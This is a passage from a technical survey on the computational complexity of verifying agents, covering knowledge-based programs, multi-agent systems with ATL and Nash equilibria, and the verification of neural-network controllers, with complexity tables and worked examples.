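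Lang and Zanuttini wrote a program of polynomial length that goes through all of these sets. They represent a knowledge state as a row of 2ⁿ bits, one for each state of the world, and the program changes one bit at a time, following a Gray code. For n = 2, the order begins 0001, 0011, 0010, 0110 and ends with 1000. To add a state to the set, the agent takes an action that either does nothing or moves the world to that state, without learning which happened. To remove a state, it takes an action that turns that state into another one already in the set.

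The program uses 4n + 1 variables, including those for bookkeeping. For n = 6 it has 25 variables and runs for more than 10¹⁹ steps. An ordinary policy with 25 variables would need at least 500 billion instructions in its code to run for that many steps and then stop.

Even without loops, knowledge-based programs can be much shorter than ordinary policies. Zanuttini and colleagues describe a task in which the agent first finds out, test by test, which clauses a hidden formula contains. It must then either declare correctly that the formula is unsatisfiable or set the variables so that the formula is true. A short knowledge-based program can do this by going through the variables one at a time and checking whether the formula could still be true with that variable set to "true". The task has a deadline, so the agent can't try every combination. If ordinary policies of polynomial length could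 meet the deadline and pick each action quickly, they would provide small circuits for satisfiability, and the polynomial hierarchy would collapse to its second level.

### What it costs to check them

Checking a polynomial-time agent is in co-NP because we can replay a failing run in polynomial time. A knowledge-based program isn't a polynomial-time agent, since at each branch the agent has to decide whether a formula is true in every state it considers possible. Zanuttini and colleagues show that finding the next action is complete for Θ₂, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with a logarithmic number of calls to a satisfiability solver.

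Lang and Zanuttini prove that checking a knowledge-based program without loops is Π₂-complete. To show that a program is faulty, we give the feedback that the agent receives on a failing run, then use a satisfiability solver to work out which branches the agent takes. A formula for the current knowledge state can become exponentially long, because we have to eliminate a variable's old value each time an action overwrites it. Lang and Zanuttini avoid this by keeping a separate copy of the variables for every step, as in bounded model checking, so each action or test result adds only its own length to the formula.

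Their proof of hardness puts the difficult condition in the goal. Given a statement ∀X ∃Y φ, the program tests every variable in X and stops, and the goal is that the agent does not then know that φ is false. This program is only a list of tests, so the proof does not show how branching on knowledge affects the complexity of verification. Zanuttini and colleagues address this by moving the condition into the program. After the tests, the agent sets a variable called "end" to true if it considers it possible that φ is true, and the goal is that "end" be true. The program succeeds on every run exactly when ∀X ∃Y φ is true.

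With loops, the problem is EXPSPACE-complete. A long enough run must repeat a combination of program position and knowledge state, and can then go on forever. The checker therefore needs room for one knowledge state and a step counter, which both fit in exponential memory.

The lower bound comes from a planning problem in which an agent observes nothing and needs one sequence of actions that is sure to reach a goal from every possible starting state. Deciding whether such a sequence exists is EXPSPACE-complete, and the sequence may be doubly exponentially long. Lang and Zanuttini's program tries actions at random, using the slow program above as a clock, and stops when the agent knows it has reached the goal or when time runs out. The property to check is that the program never stops with the agent knowing this. This holds exactly when no successful sequence exists, so checking the property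 also solves the planning problem.

The next table compares these results with those for ordinary policies when the goal concerns the state itself. Lang and Zanuttini prove the two completeness results for knowledge-based programs and show that verifying ordinary policies without loops is in co-NP. The other entries follow from counting configurations and from the earlier results on graphs and variables.

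| Agent | States listed one by one | States described by variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy, no loops | NL-complete | co-NP-complete |
| Ordinary policy with loops | NL-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Knowledge-based program, no loops | in co-NP | Π₂-complete |
| Knowledge-based program with loops | in PSPACE | EXPSPACE-complete |

If the states are listed, a knowledge state is a subset of a short list, and we can update it in polynomial time. This is why the complexity of the problem without loops falls to co-NP. Zanuttini and colleagues show that the same happens for succinct descriptions whenever the agent's knowledge is easy to track.

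The EXPSPACE result depends on very long runs. If every run stops after at most b actions, and b is written in unary, the method for programs without loops also works for programs with loops, so checking is in Π₂.

### Policies that call a planner

An agent can also choose an intermediate target and leave the route to a planner. Saribatur and Eiter study such policies in *Reactive Policies with Planning for Action Languages*. The checker receives the rules for choosing targets, a planner that returns plans guaranteed to reach a given target, and a succinct description of the environment. The policy works if every run eventually reaches the main goal.

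In their example, an agent has to find a missing person on a grid with obstacles. It can see only along its own row and column, and its policy is to go to the farthest reachable point in sight until the person comes into view. Suppose the agent starts in the corner (1, 1) of a 3 × 3 grid, with an obstacle at the far end of its row and a clear column. It goes to (3, 1). If the person is in the row it can now see, the search succeeds. But if another obstacle blocks that row, the farthest visible point may be the corner it came from, in which case the agent goes back and forth forever.

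Saribatur and Eiter prove that deciding whether such a policy works is in PSPACE if the planner's plans have polynomial length and single transitions are easy to check. A failing run can be exponentially long, but the checker can guess it one jump at a time, from one target to the next. The problem is PSPACE-complete for environments written in a fragment of C, a language whose rules describe how actions change facts. Checking an ordinary policy with loops is also PSPACE-complete in succinct environments. The planner does not raise the complexity class because an algorithm with polynomial memory can answer each planning question itself.

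This result assumes that the planner is correct. If recognising the planner's plans is no harder than verifying them by brute force, then checking that all its plans work is in Π₃, and checking that it finds a short plan whenever one exists is in Π₄. Both classes are contained in PSPACE.

### Grouping states that the policy cannot tell apart

At the start of the grid example, the agent can't see four of the nine cells. The person is in one of them, and each of the other three may or may not contain an obstacle, which gives 4 × 2³ = 32 arrangements (fewer if we exclude those where the agent can't reach the person). The policy gives the same target in all of them, so Saribatur and Eiter treat them as a single state. On a 5 × 5 grid, 16 unseen cells give 524,288 arrangements, which again form a single state if the agent sees the same things in each.

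Grouping states can introduce failures that can't really happen. Suppose one state in group P can lead to group Q, and a different state in Q can lead to a failure. The groups then appear to allow a run from P to the failure, although no real run takes both steps. Saribatur and Eiter rule this out with a condition they call properness, which allows a step from P to Q only if every state in Q can follow from some state in P. We can then trace any path through the groups backwards to a real run. Checking this condition is in Π₂.

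*Reactive Maintenance Policies over Equalized States in Dynamic Environments*, by Saribatur, Baral and Eiter, extends the method to environments that change while the agent acts. In its example, the agent searches a supermarket for a person who may be walking around. No policy can guarantee catching a person who keeps moving away, so the agent must succeed only when the person stands still for k steps. For a 5 × 9 supermarket, the paper's policy achieves this with k = 9. Checking a policy of this kind is PSPACE-complete, and deciding whether one exists is NEXPTIME-complete.

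Grouping doesn't generally improve these worst-case results, because there may still be exponentially many groups. But it helps if the number of groups is at most proportional to the logarithm of the number of states. For example, 100 variables give about 10³⁰ states, but the policy might distinguish only a few hundred groups. We can then use a satisfiability solver to check, for each pair of groups, whether some state in one can lead to some state in the other, and search the small graph that results. If single transitions and group membership are easy to check, both verification and design become Θ₂-complete.

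### Restricting agents to forms that are easy to check

Limiting the length of an agent's program makes it easier to decide whether a working one exists. Lang and Zanuttini's follow-up shows that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete for knowledge-based programs of unlimited length. With a length limit, it is Σ₃-complete for programs without loops and EXPSPACE-complete for programs with them. For programs with loops, the length-limited problem is in the same class as checking a given program, because guessing a short program adds no power to an algorithm that can use exponential memory.

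Agents with compact descriptions are harder to check, so one could require agents to be given as tables or in other forms that are easy to check. This is a reasonable requirement for achievement properties in explicit history-independent environments, because memory gives an agent no advantage there.

In other environments, the restriction can exclude every agent that would succeed, as Laurence and colleagues warn about reactive agents. A controller can remember more, but it may need exponentially many memory states to do what a short program can, as in the earlier example of repeating revealed bits. The restriction may also make verification no easier, since in history-dependent environments checking a one-line table can be as hard as checking an arbitrary polynomial-time program.

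Unfolding a compact agent before checking it doesn't avoid the computational work. Checking the unfolded policy belongs to an easier complexity class, but only because the work is measured relative to the length of the description, which may now be exponentially longer. Unfolding is still useful when the resulting policy is short. Zanuttini and colleagues suggest sending a robot explorer a compact program, which it can unfold before acting so that it doesn't have to reason at every step.

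Forms that are easy for a computer to check may also be hard for people to write and understand. Lang and Zanuttini (2015), in *Probabilistic Knowledge-Based Programs*, extend their programs to uncertain beliefs and intend them for experts, who would write a policy in a natural, compact language and have a computer verify it. In Minesweeper, the knowledge-based program repeats one instruction for every cell, while the equivalent ordinary policy is a branching diagram of clicks and results. The diagram is easier to check step by step, but the program shows much more clearly what the agent is supposed to do.

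## Systems of several agents

Two driverless cars, A and B, meet at opposite ends of a single-lane bridge. Every second, both decide at the same moment whether to go or wait. If only one goes, it crosses, and the other can cross later. If both go, they crash and neither ever gets across. Whether a system of several agents behaves as it should can mean three different things.

| Question | Answer for the bridge |
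|---|---|
| Do the given agents together have the property? | They both cross if A goes at once and B waits one second before going. |
| Can some of the agents secure the property, whatever the others do? | A cannot secure its own crossing, because B might wait whenever A waits and go whenever A goes. A and B together can get both cars across. |
| Does the property hold if every agent pursues its own goal? | They both cross if each car wants to cross and neither can do better by changing only its own plan. |

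Checking given agents is verification, as before. Determining what some agents can guarantee, or what agents with their own goals will do, also requires searching for strategies, so these questions include a design problem.

### Checking a given group

In a bounded environment, a group of given agents is no harder to check than a single agent. We can combine the k agents' programs into one that gives each program the part of the run that its agent can see and returns the list of their actions. The combined program is about as long as the k programs together, and we can still replay a failing run in polynomial time. Checking an achievement or maintenance property therefore remains co-NP-complete.

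The number of agents matters more when runs can be long and each agent has an explicit description. Suppose five robots move around a warehouse with 100 squares. Listing each robot's positions separately takes 500 lines, but the group has 100⁵ = 10 billion joint positions. A sixth robot raises this to a trillion. Checking a maintenance property is NL-complete for one finite-state controller in an explicit environment, but PSPACE-complete for a group of them, as it is for the concurrent programs that Lomuscio and Raimondi studied.

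The number of joint actions also grows exponentially with the number of agents. If 20 agents have two actions each, every state has 1,048,576 joint actions. Rajasekaran and Vardi (2026) point out in *Modeling Concurrent Multi-Agent Systems* that an explicit table of next states for k agents must therefore have at least 2ᵏ rows per state. Software almost never contains such a table, because a short program can usually compute the next state.

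### Scenario charts

Engineers often specify how components should interact by drawing scenarios. A live sequence chart (LSC) has a line for each component and arrows for the messages between them. Harel, Maoz and Segall give the example of a mobile phone in *Some Results on the Expressive Power and Complexity of LSCs*. Whenever the user closes the cover, the chip must tell the speaker to go silent, and the speaker must do so. The display must also show the time and then turn its background green. The chart fixes the order of the display's two steps, but the speaker may go silent before, between or after them.

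Bontemps and Schobbens (2005), in *The complexity of live sequence charts*, proved that checking a centralised implementation (a single automaton) against live sequence charts is co-NP-complete. Checking a distributed implementation, with a separate automaton for each component, is PSPACE-complete. Harel and colleagues explain that the co-NP result covers only closed systems, which receive no messages from outside. Checking a centralised system that has to respond to an environment is also PSPACE-complete.

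The co-NP-hardness proof uses the travelling salesman problem, with an automaton that moves from city to city and adds up the distances. The opening part of the chart matches any trip that visits every city exactly once, and the rest requires the total distance to be at least k. The automaton violates the chart exactly when there is a tour shorter than k. Verification is hard even though the automaton is explicit, because one short chart covers every order of visiting the cities.

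For distributed systems, the proof again encodes a Turing machine, but with a separate automaton for each memory cell. Suppose the machine has 10 control states and 100 cells, each holding 0 or 1. Each automaton records its cell's contents and either the control state, if the head is at that cell, or that the head is elsewhere. It therefore needs 2 × 11 = 22 states. The whole description lists only 2,200 states, but they can combine in about 10¹³⁴ ways. The chart requires only that a computation that starts also halts, so the difficulty comes from the number of components rather than from the property.

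Bontemps and Schobbens consider the centralised problem "of little interest to industry" and the distributed one the real problem. The difference in difficulty is even greater for design. Deciding whether a centralised implementation exists is EXPTIME-complete, and for some families of charts with parameter n, every such implementation needs memory exponential in n log n. Deciding whether a distributed implementation exists is undecidable, because each component can act only on the messages it has seen itself.

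### Agents run by logic programs

Another line of work describes agents by rules and facts. In *Complexity of verification of fuzzy multi-agent systems* (Dekhtyar and Valiev, 2015), each agent has a database and a box for incoming messages. A logic program determines which actions the agent may currently take, and a selection rule picks some of them. The chosen actions update the database and send messages to other agents.

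With m possible facts, there are 2ᵐ possible databases, so the number of joint states is exponential in the length of the description. The number can be doubly exponential if the rules contain variables. For example, a relation between three objects chosen from a list of ten gives 10³ = 1,000 possible facts and 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible databases.

Dekhtyar and Valiev study systems whose events have degrees of possibility, numbers between 0 and 1 that need not add up to 1. For a version of CTL with these degrees, their algorithm takes time linear in the length of the formula and exponential in the size of the system, or doubly exponential if the rules contain variables. In one example, a buyer and a seller take turns making offers, and the possibility of a deal at a price of 80 is at least 0.1 and at most 0.4. Dekhtyar and Valiev suspect that most of their bounds cannot be improved much in the worst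 case, but they expect practical systems to be easier to verify because most joint states are unreachable.

Dekhtyar, Dikovsky and Valiev (2003), in *On feasible cases of checking multi-agent systems behavior*, identified restrictions on agents' programs and actions under which checking a system's behaviour takes deterministic or nondeterministic polynomial time. *On complexity of verification of interacting agents' behavior* (2006) proves tight complexity bounds for checking temporal properties under similar restrictions.

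Verification can be easier if the agents never delete a fact or a message. With m possible facts and messages in total, the joint state can change at most m times. If the system is deterministic, we can simulate it until nothing changes, which takes polynomial time when each step does. If the agents have choices, a failing run has at most m changes, so checking an achievement or maintenance property is in co-NP.

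### When the group is small

If the number of agents is fixed, the joint graph has polynomial size and we can search it in polynomial time. But the exponent grows with the number of agents, so three agents with 1,000 states each have 10⁹ joint states and six have 10¹⁸. We would prefer an algorithm that takes time f(k) × nᶜ for k agents and input size n, where f is any computable function and the exponent c doesn't depend on k. A problem with such an algorithm is called fixed-parameter tractable.

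Checking a group is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents alone, because the problem of deciding whether a network of n people contains k who are all friends with one another can be reduced to it. The environment gives each of k agents the name of one person, then has the agents report these names two at a time. If the two people named are friends, the environment moves on to the next pair. Otherwise the run ends safely. If every pair are friends, the environment enters a bad state. The group therefore avoids the bad state exactly when no k people are all friends. Each agent needs about n memory states, and the environment needs polynomially many.

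A fixed-parameter algorithm for checking groups would therefore give a fixed-parameter algorithm for finding k friends. Most complexity theorists think no such algorithm exists, although nobody has proved this.

Checking becomes feasible if the number of agents and each agent's memory are both small. Six agents with four memory states each have 4⁶ = 4,096 joint memory states, however large the environment is. If the environment is given explicitly and each agent's table is given by a short program, the search time is about 4,096 times a polynomial in the size of the input.

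### What a coalition can secure

Alternating-time temporal logic (ATL) describes what groups of agents can achieve. The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩φ means that the agents in coalition A have strategies that make φ true on every resulting run, whatever the other agents do. In the bridge example, ⟨⟨A, B⟩⟩ F (both across) is true and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F (A across) is false. ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ G ¬crash is true because A can wait forever.

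In ATL, a single temporal operator follows each ⟨⟨A⟩⟩. ATL* allows any LTL combination of operators there, while coalition logic allows only X, which describes what the agents can secure in one step. All three allow negation and nesting, so a formula can express that one coalition can prevent another from ever being able to win.

Evaluating each occurrence of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ in an ATL formula thus means solving a design problem. If every agent sees the whole state, the backward method for designing a single agent also works for a coalition, and checking an ATL formula on an explicit system takes polynomial time. On succinct systems, the problem is EXPTIME-complete.

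Agents often see only part of the state. A uniform memoryless strategy picks an action based only on the current state, and picks the same action in any two states the agent can't tell apart. It is a reactive agent whose table has one entry per observation. With 20 observations and two actions, there are about a million such tables. If the agent instead observes 20 on/off variables, each table has 1,048,576 entries.

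There are two ways to define success when an agent has limited information. Suppose a robot faces two doors and doesn't know which one has a prize behind it. Under the objective definition, the robot can get the prize, because one of its actions works in the actual state. Under the subjective definition it can't, because its strategy has to work in every state the robot considers possible, and neither door does. The subjective definition is better for asking whether an agent can knowingly succeed.

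On explicit systems, checking ATL with uniform memoryless strategies is complete for Δ₂, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with calls to an NP solver. The algorithm evaluates the ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ operators from the innermost outwards. For each one, it uses the solver to find the states in which the coalition has strategies of this kind that achieve the goal.

This result counts the full table of joint actions as part of the input size. *Model Checking Abilities of Agents* uses a finer measure of input size, under which the problem is complete for Δ₃, which uses a Σ₂ solver instead of an NP solver. ATL with perfect information is in the same class under this measure, so the apparent advantage of perfect information depends partly on how we measure the input.

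### Coalitions in succinct systems

*The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) shows that verifying ATL and ATL* properties is P^NEXP-complete when Boolean variables and formulas describe the system. P^NEXP is the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an oracle for NEXPTIME. The table shows these results alongside earlier ones, all for uniform memoryless strategies.

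| Language | Definition of success | Explicit system | Succinct system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coalition logic | objective | P | PSPACE |
| Coalition logic | subjective | between NP and Δ₂ | P^NEXP |
| ATL | either | Δ₂ | P^NEXP |
| ATL* | either | PSPACE | P^NEXP |
| Strategy logic with knowledge | set by the formula | PSPACE | exponential time with polynomially many alternations |

For the upper bound, the algorithm first writes out the whole system, which takes exponential time. It then works outwards through the formula as before, in each round asking an NP solver about every state at once. Each round involves exponentially many questions, each exponentially long, but the number of rounds is at most the length of the formula. Using results by Enrico Malizia, He and colleagues show that any problem solved this way can also be solved in polynomial time with a NEXPTIME oracle.

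The lower bound comes from the problem of finding the largest binary number x₁x₂…x_w that satisfies a condition and deciding whether its last digit is 1. We can find the digits in order by asking whether each one can be 1, given the digits already found. For example, suppose there are two digits and the condition is that they are not both 1. Then x₁ can be 1, but x₂ can't be 1 as well, so the largest number is 10 and its last digit is 0.

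He and colleagues turn this problem into a game with one stage for each digit. At stage i, the coalition must set xᵢ to 1, claim values for the earlier digits and choose the later ones. An opponent then either tests the resulting number against the condition or challenges one of the claims. If the opponent challenges a claim that digit j is 1, the coalition must then win from stage j. If the challenged claim is that digit j is 0, the ATL formula requires that the coalition cannot win from stage j.

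In the example, the coalition loses at stage 2 whatever it claims. If it claims that x₁ is 1, the opponent tests the number 11, which violates the condition. If it claims that x₁ is 0, the number 01 passes the test, but the opponent challenges the claim, which fails because the coalition could have won from stage 1 with the number 10. In general, the coalition can win from the last stage exactly when the last digit of the largest number is 1.

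The full proof uses harder conditions, of the form "there are Boolean functions f₁ to fₘ such that, for all values of y₁ to yₙ, this formula is true". Each function has its own agent, which sees only that function's inputs. The agent's strategy is a complete truth table for the function, which has more than a billion entries if the function has 30 inputs. Having to guess such tables makes the problem as hard as any in NEXPTIME.

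Coalition logic is easier under the objective definition because only the coalition's actions in the current state matter. Under the subjective definition, a single agent still needs only one action, since all the states it considers possible look the same to it. In a coalition, however, the states that one member considers possible may look different to another, who then needs a separate action for each case. A question about one step can therefore involve exponentially long tables of actions.

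ATL* is no harder to check than ATL on succinct systems because the system is already exponentially larger than its description, and the automaton for an LTL formula adds only another exponential factor. MCMAS, a tool for checking systems of agents, supports ATL but not ATL*. He and colleagues suggest that the difference in complexity between the two logics on explicit systems may explain this, and that an efficient extension of the tool to ATL* is worth investigating.

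### Where the earlier proof failed

In 2015, Huang, Chen and Su classified ATL and ATL* on succinct systems with imperfect information as NEXPTIME-complete. There is reason to doubt this, because it would imply that NEXPTIME equals co-NEXPTIME, which few complexity theorists expect. The implication holds because negating a formula swaps the answers "yes" and "no" in a system with one start state.

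He and colleagues found an error in each half of the proof. The hardness half translated problems into formulas of the form ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X f under the objective definition. These formulas belong to coalition logic, so checking them needs only polynomial memory and can't be NEXPTIME-hard unless NEXPTIME equals PSPACE. The other half was meant to show that the problem is in NEXPTIME, but its exponential-time algorithm alternates between "there exists" and "for all" polynomially many times. NEXPTIME allows only "there exists", so the algorithm proves a weaker upper bound.

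Checking strategy logic with knowledge is complete for the larger class that this algorithm does fit, which contains P^NEXP and lies within EXPSPACE. Formulas in this logic can name strategies, assign them to agents and describe what agents know. For example, a formula can express that A has a strategy such that, for every strategy for B, some strategy for C leads to the goal. On a succinct system, each strategy is an exponentially long table, and only the length of the formula limits the number of alternations between "some" and "every". He and colleagues prove that checking is complete for the class even without the knowledge operators and "until".

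### Teams in bounded environments

The agents that represent Boolean functions also show how a team differs from a single agent. Suppose the environment reveals bits y₁ to yₙ and each agent sees only some of them. Every agent then outputs one bit, and the environment moves to the goal if a given formula is true. The team can guarantee success only if suitable Boolean functions exist, and deciding whether they do is NEXPTIME-complete. For one agent that sees every bit, the design problem is only PSPACE-complete.

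For example, suppose one agent sees y₁, another sees y₂, and each has to output the bit that the other sees. A single agent that sees both bits can do this, but the team can't. Searching the game tree no longer works, because an agent must act the same way on two branches it can't tell apart. Instead, we can guess a table for each agent and check all the runs, which takes exponential time.

### When every agent has its own goal

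In ATL, a coalition can achieve a goal only if it has a strategy that works whatever the other agents do. Rational verification instead assumes that every agent pursues its own goal. The agents' strategies form a Nash equilibrium if no agent can improve its result by changing only its own strategy. The basic question is whether some equilibrium leads to a run that satisfies a given property φ. To check whether all equilibria do, we check whether any leads to a run that violates φ.

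In the bridge example, both cars cross in every equilibrium. If their strategies led to a crash, A could instead wait at that moment, let B cross and then follow. If both waited forever, either could cross instead. If only one ever crossed, the other could cross after it.

Gutierrez, Najib and colleagues (2022) report in *On the Complexity of Rational Verification* that the problem is 2EXPTIME-complete when the goals and φ are LTL formulas, even for explicit systems. In an equilibrium, an agent whose goal fails cannot achieve it by deviating, so the other agents must be able to block that goal after any deviation. Deciding whether they can means solving a two-player game with an LTL goal, which is the same problem as LTL synthesis.

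Simpler goals make the problem much easier. Goals can be written in GR(1), a fragment of LTL for conditions of the form "if certain things happen infinitely often, then certain others do too". For example, a car's goal might be to cross the bridge infinitely often if the bridge is free infinitely often. Goals can also be mean-payoff, where each state has a number for each agent and each agent tries to maximise the long-run average of its own numbers.

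| Agents' goals | Property φ | Does some equilibrium have the property? |
|---|---|---|
| LTL | LTL | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| GR(1) | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| GR(1) | GR(1) | fixed-parameter tractable in the number of agents |
| mean payoff | LTL | PSPACE-complete |
| mean payoff | GR(1) | NP-complete |

For GR(1) goals, Gutierrez and colleagues reduce the search for an equilibrium to the search for one run that eventually repeats. If an agent whose goal fails on this run chooses a different action at any step, the system enters a state where the other agents can block its goal. We can compute these states by solving two-player games, so we don't have to search through whole strategies.

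The problem is PSPACE-hard when φ is an arbitrary LTL formula, because if every agent's goal is trivially true, every combination of strategies is an equilibrium, and the problem becomes whether the system has a run that satisfies φ. With mean payoffs, one can also look for an outcome that maximises the total payoff or the payoff of the worst-off agent. Gutierrez and colleagues show that these problems are PSPACE-complete or NP-complete.

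### Checking a proposed equilibrium

To check whether a proposed set of strategies, one for each agent, forms an equilibrium, we first simulate the group to see which agents reach their goals. Then, for each agent that fails, we keep the other strategies fixed and search for a run on which that agent succeeds. Rajasekaran and Vardi analysed this problem for agents that each aim to reach a goal state. They chose these simple goals because the complexity of LTL goals can hide the complexity of the interaction.

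| Description of system and strategies | Does an equilibrium with given winners exist? | Do the given strategies form one? |
|---|---|---|
| explicit, with a full table of joint actions | P-complete | in PSPACE |
| circuits | EXPTIME-complete | PSPACE-complete |

If the number of agents is fixed, checking explicit strategies takes polynomial time. When the number is not fixed, Rajasekaran and Vardi prove that checking is PSPACE-complete on explicit systems where agents take turns. Only one agent acts in each state of such a system, so the transition table can be short even with many agents. They leave open whether the result holds when agents act simultaneously, and explain that the usual proofs fail because the table then has at least 2ᵏ rows for k agents.

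The size of the table prevents this problem from being PSPACE-complete under reductions that use logarithmic memory. The table has 2ᵏ rows for k agents, so an input of length N can describe at most log₂ N agents. Each agent's memory state takes at most about log₂ N bits, so a joint state takes at most about (log₂ N)² bits. A nondeterministic search can therefore check the equilibrium in roughly that much memory. By the hierarchy theorems, some problems in PSPACE need far more memory, so they can't be reduced to this one in logarithmic memory.

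The table of joint actions also explains why Bouyer and colleagues classified the existence problem for explicit systems as NP-complete, whereas Rajasekaran and Vardi later placed it in P. The NP-hardness proof used a system in which one agent makes every choice, which again allows a short table. A full table makes the input so long that an algorithm can go through all joint actions in polynomial time.

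All these results on equilibria assume that the agents see the whole state. Gutierrez and colleagues report that rational verification with imperfect information is undecidable, even for explicit systems. It becomes decidable if agents may use only uniform memoryless strategies, because there are finitely many such strategies. Strategy logic can then express that strategies form an equilibrium, so the problem is in PSPACE for explicit systems. But this restriction can exclude equilibria in which agents have to remember who deviated.

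## Agents controlled by neural networks

A neural network that controls a robot takes a list of numbers describing what the robot observes and returns numbers that determine the robot's next action. The environment responds, and the network receives a new observation. After training, the network is a fixed program, so it can be the agent in the verification problem. A feedforward network computes each action from the current observation alone. A recurrent network also uses its memory, a list of numbers carried over from the previous step.

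We can verify a single pass through the network or whole runs of the agent. A network that never moves a robot more than 10 centimetres per step can still take it 3 metres off course in 30 steps.

### One pass through the network

Each unit in a network computes a weighted sum of its inputs using fixed weights, adds a constant and applies an activation function to the result z. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). If z is at least 0, the unit is active and outputs z. Otherwise it is inactive and outputs 0. In each case, the output is a linear function of the inputs.

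Suppose a robot is at position x in a corridor 4 metres long, and its network sets its speed to y = u + v, where

u = max(0, x − 1) and v = max(0, 3 − x).

To find out whether the speed can exceed 3, we go through the four cases.

| u | v | Positions | Speed | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| active | active | 1 to 3 | (x − 1) + (3 − x) = 2 | 2 |
| active | inactive | 3 to 4 | x − 1 | 3 |
| inactive | active | 0 to 1 | 3 − x | 3 |
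| inactive | inactive | none | | |

The speed never exceeds 3. A limit of 2.5 would fail, for example at x = 0.

With n units there are up to 2ⁿ cases. In each one, looking for a violation means solving a system of linear inequalities, which takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a violation exists is therefore in NP, since we can guess the right case and solve it, and verifying that there is none is in co-NP. If the number of units has a fixed limit, we can try every case in polynomial time.

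For hardness, we can build a network that evaluates a formula with three terms per clause. The inputs are numbers from 0 to 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false, and "not a" becomes 1 − a. A clause with terms a, b and c becomes

1 − max(0, 1 − a − b − c),

which is 1 if any term is true and 0 if none is. The formula is true when every clause has the value 1. But an input of ½ is neither true nor false, and two such inputs could make a clause look true. Two extra units per input prevent this by computing max(0, x − ½) + max(0, ½ − x), the distance from x to ½, which equals ½ only when x is 0 or 1. If we count an output as a violation when all clauses have the value 1 and all these distances are ½, a violation exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable. Finding a violation is therefore NP-complete, and verification is co-NP-complete.

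Katz and colleagues announced this result in 2017, but in *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks*, Sälzer and Lange (2022) found gaps in both halves of the proof. The half proving membership in NP relied on guessing a violating input without limiting its number of digits. Guessing the active units instead avoids this problem and shows that if a violating input exists, one has polynomial length. The half proving NP-hardness did not reliably force the inputs to be true or false. Katz and colleagues later repaired the hardness half. Sälzer and Lange repaired both halves and also proved that one hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness.

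### Rounding and other activation functions

These proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, so a guarantee for the exact network can fail for the one that runs. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, 2026) works out how rounding changes the complexity of finding a violation. It compares properties made of linear inequalities with properties that can refer to individual bits.

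| Arithmetic | Linear inequalities | Properties of bits |
|---|---|---|
| Network already stored in rounded form | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Fixed-point, number of bits given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| Floating-point with a fixed exponent width, precision given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-complete |
| General floating-point, widths given separately | NP-complete | PSPACE-hard, in NEXPTIME |

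In the last three rows, the input gives the number of bits in ordinary digits, so a short input can require exponentially long numbers. Alsmann and colleagues attribute the increase in difficulty in a 2021 PSPACE-hardness result to the richer properties being verified, although many readers had attributed it to rounding itself. Their table shows that the increase also depends on how the input gives the number of bits, because verifying even properties of bits is NP-complete for a network already stored in rounded form.

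For networks with smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, even the decidability of exact verification depends on unproved hypotheses. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026) show in *Iterated Narrow Networks* that if we allow a small error and ignore borderline cases, finding a violation is NP-complete, even for networks with at most six units per layer.

Measuring how often a network fails is harder than finding one failure. *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that computing the exact share of inputs that satisfy a property is #P-hard, even for a recurrent network that runs for one step. A #P-hard problem is at least as hard as counting a formula's satisfying assignments.

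### Feeding the output back in

The simplest environment for a network copies the agent's last action into the next state, so the network's output becomes its next input. Bournez and colleagues studied such loops for ReLU networks with at most four units per layer. The property to verify is that no run starting in a given region ever enters a given bad region.

| Limit on the number of passes | Can a run enter the bad region? | Do all runs avoid it? |
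|---|---|---|
| T, counted at its full value | NP-complete | co-NP-complete |
| T, in ordinary digits | NEXPTIME-complete | co-NEXPTIME-complete |
| none | undecidable | undecidable |

These results follow the same pattern as Stewart's for history-dependent environments, although here the next state depends only on the current one. A real number can have unlimited digits, so a state of four numbers can store an entire history.

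The proof stores a Turing machine's tape as a number in base 4, writing 1 for each 0 on the tape and 3 for each 1. The tape 101 becomes the digits 313, which give

3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 55/64.

A number of at least 3/4 encodes a tape that starts with 1, and a number of at most 1/2 encodes a tape that starts with 0. To remove a leading 1, the network multiplies by 4 and subtracts 3, which turns 55/64, the code for 101, into 7/16, the code for 01. Ordinary binary would not work, because 0.0111… and 0.1000… are the same number. Reading the first binary digit would also require a function that jumps at 1/2, and ReLU networks can only compute continuous functions.

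A starting region also contains numbers that are not valid codes. Bournez and colleagues' main new idea is to have the network check one digit of each code per pass and record any error in the fourth number, which can never decrease. The bad region includes only states where the fourth number is 0, so an invalid code cannot produce a false alarm. If the Turing machine is universal (able to simulate any other), the problem is undecidable even for one fixed network, meaning that no algorithm can determine for every starting point whether the network's run enters the bad region.

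The proof needs exact arithmetic because every move along the tape multiplies errors by 4, so an error of 2⁻⁶⁴ grows to 1 after 32 moves.

A recurrent network has finite memory if its numbers have fixed precision. Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025), in *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, note that a recurrent network with D memory numbers of p bits each is a finite automaton with 2^(pD) states. With 64 numbers of 32 bits, that is about 10⁶¹⁶ states. If the environment also has fixed precision and no other memory, the whole system can be treated as an environment described by on/off variables. Checking a maintenance property without a time limit is then in PSPACE, and it is PSPACE-complete because ReLU units can compute logic gates.

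A network with a single ReLU has only two cases to analyse in one pass. But according to *Contributions to Semialgebraic-Set-Based Stability Verification of Dynamical Systems with Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (2025), it is NP-hard in general to decide whether a closed loop containing a one-neuron network is asymptotically stable, meaning that it settles down after a disturbance. Bournez and colleagues believe, but have not proved, that networks that never increase the distance between two inputs avoid the hardest cases.

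### A verifier for agents with memory

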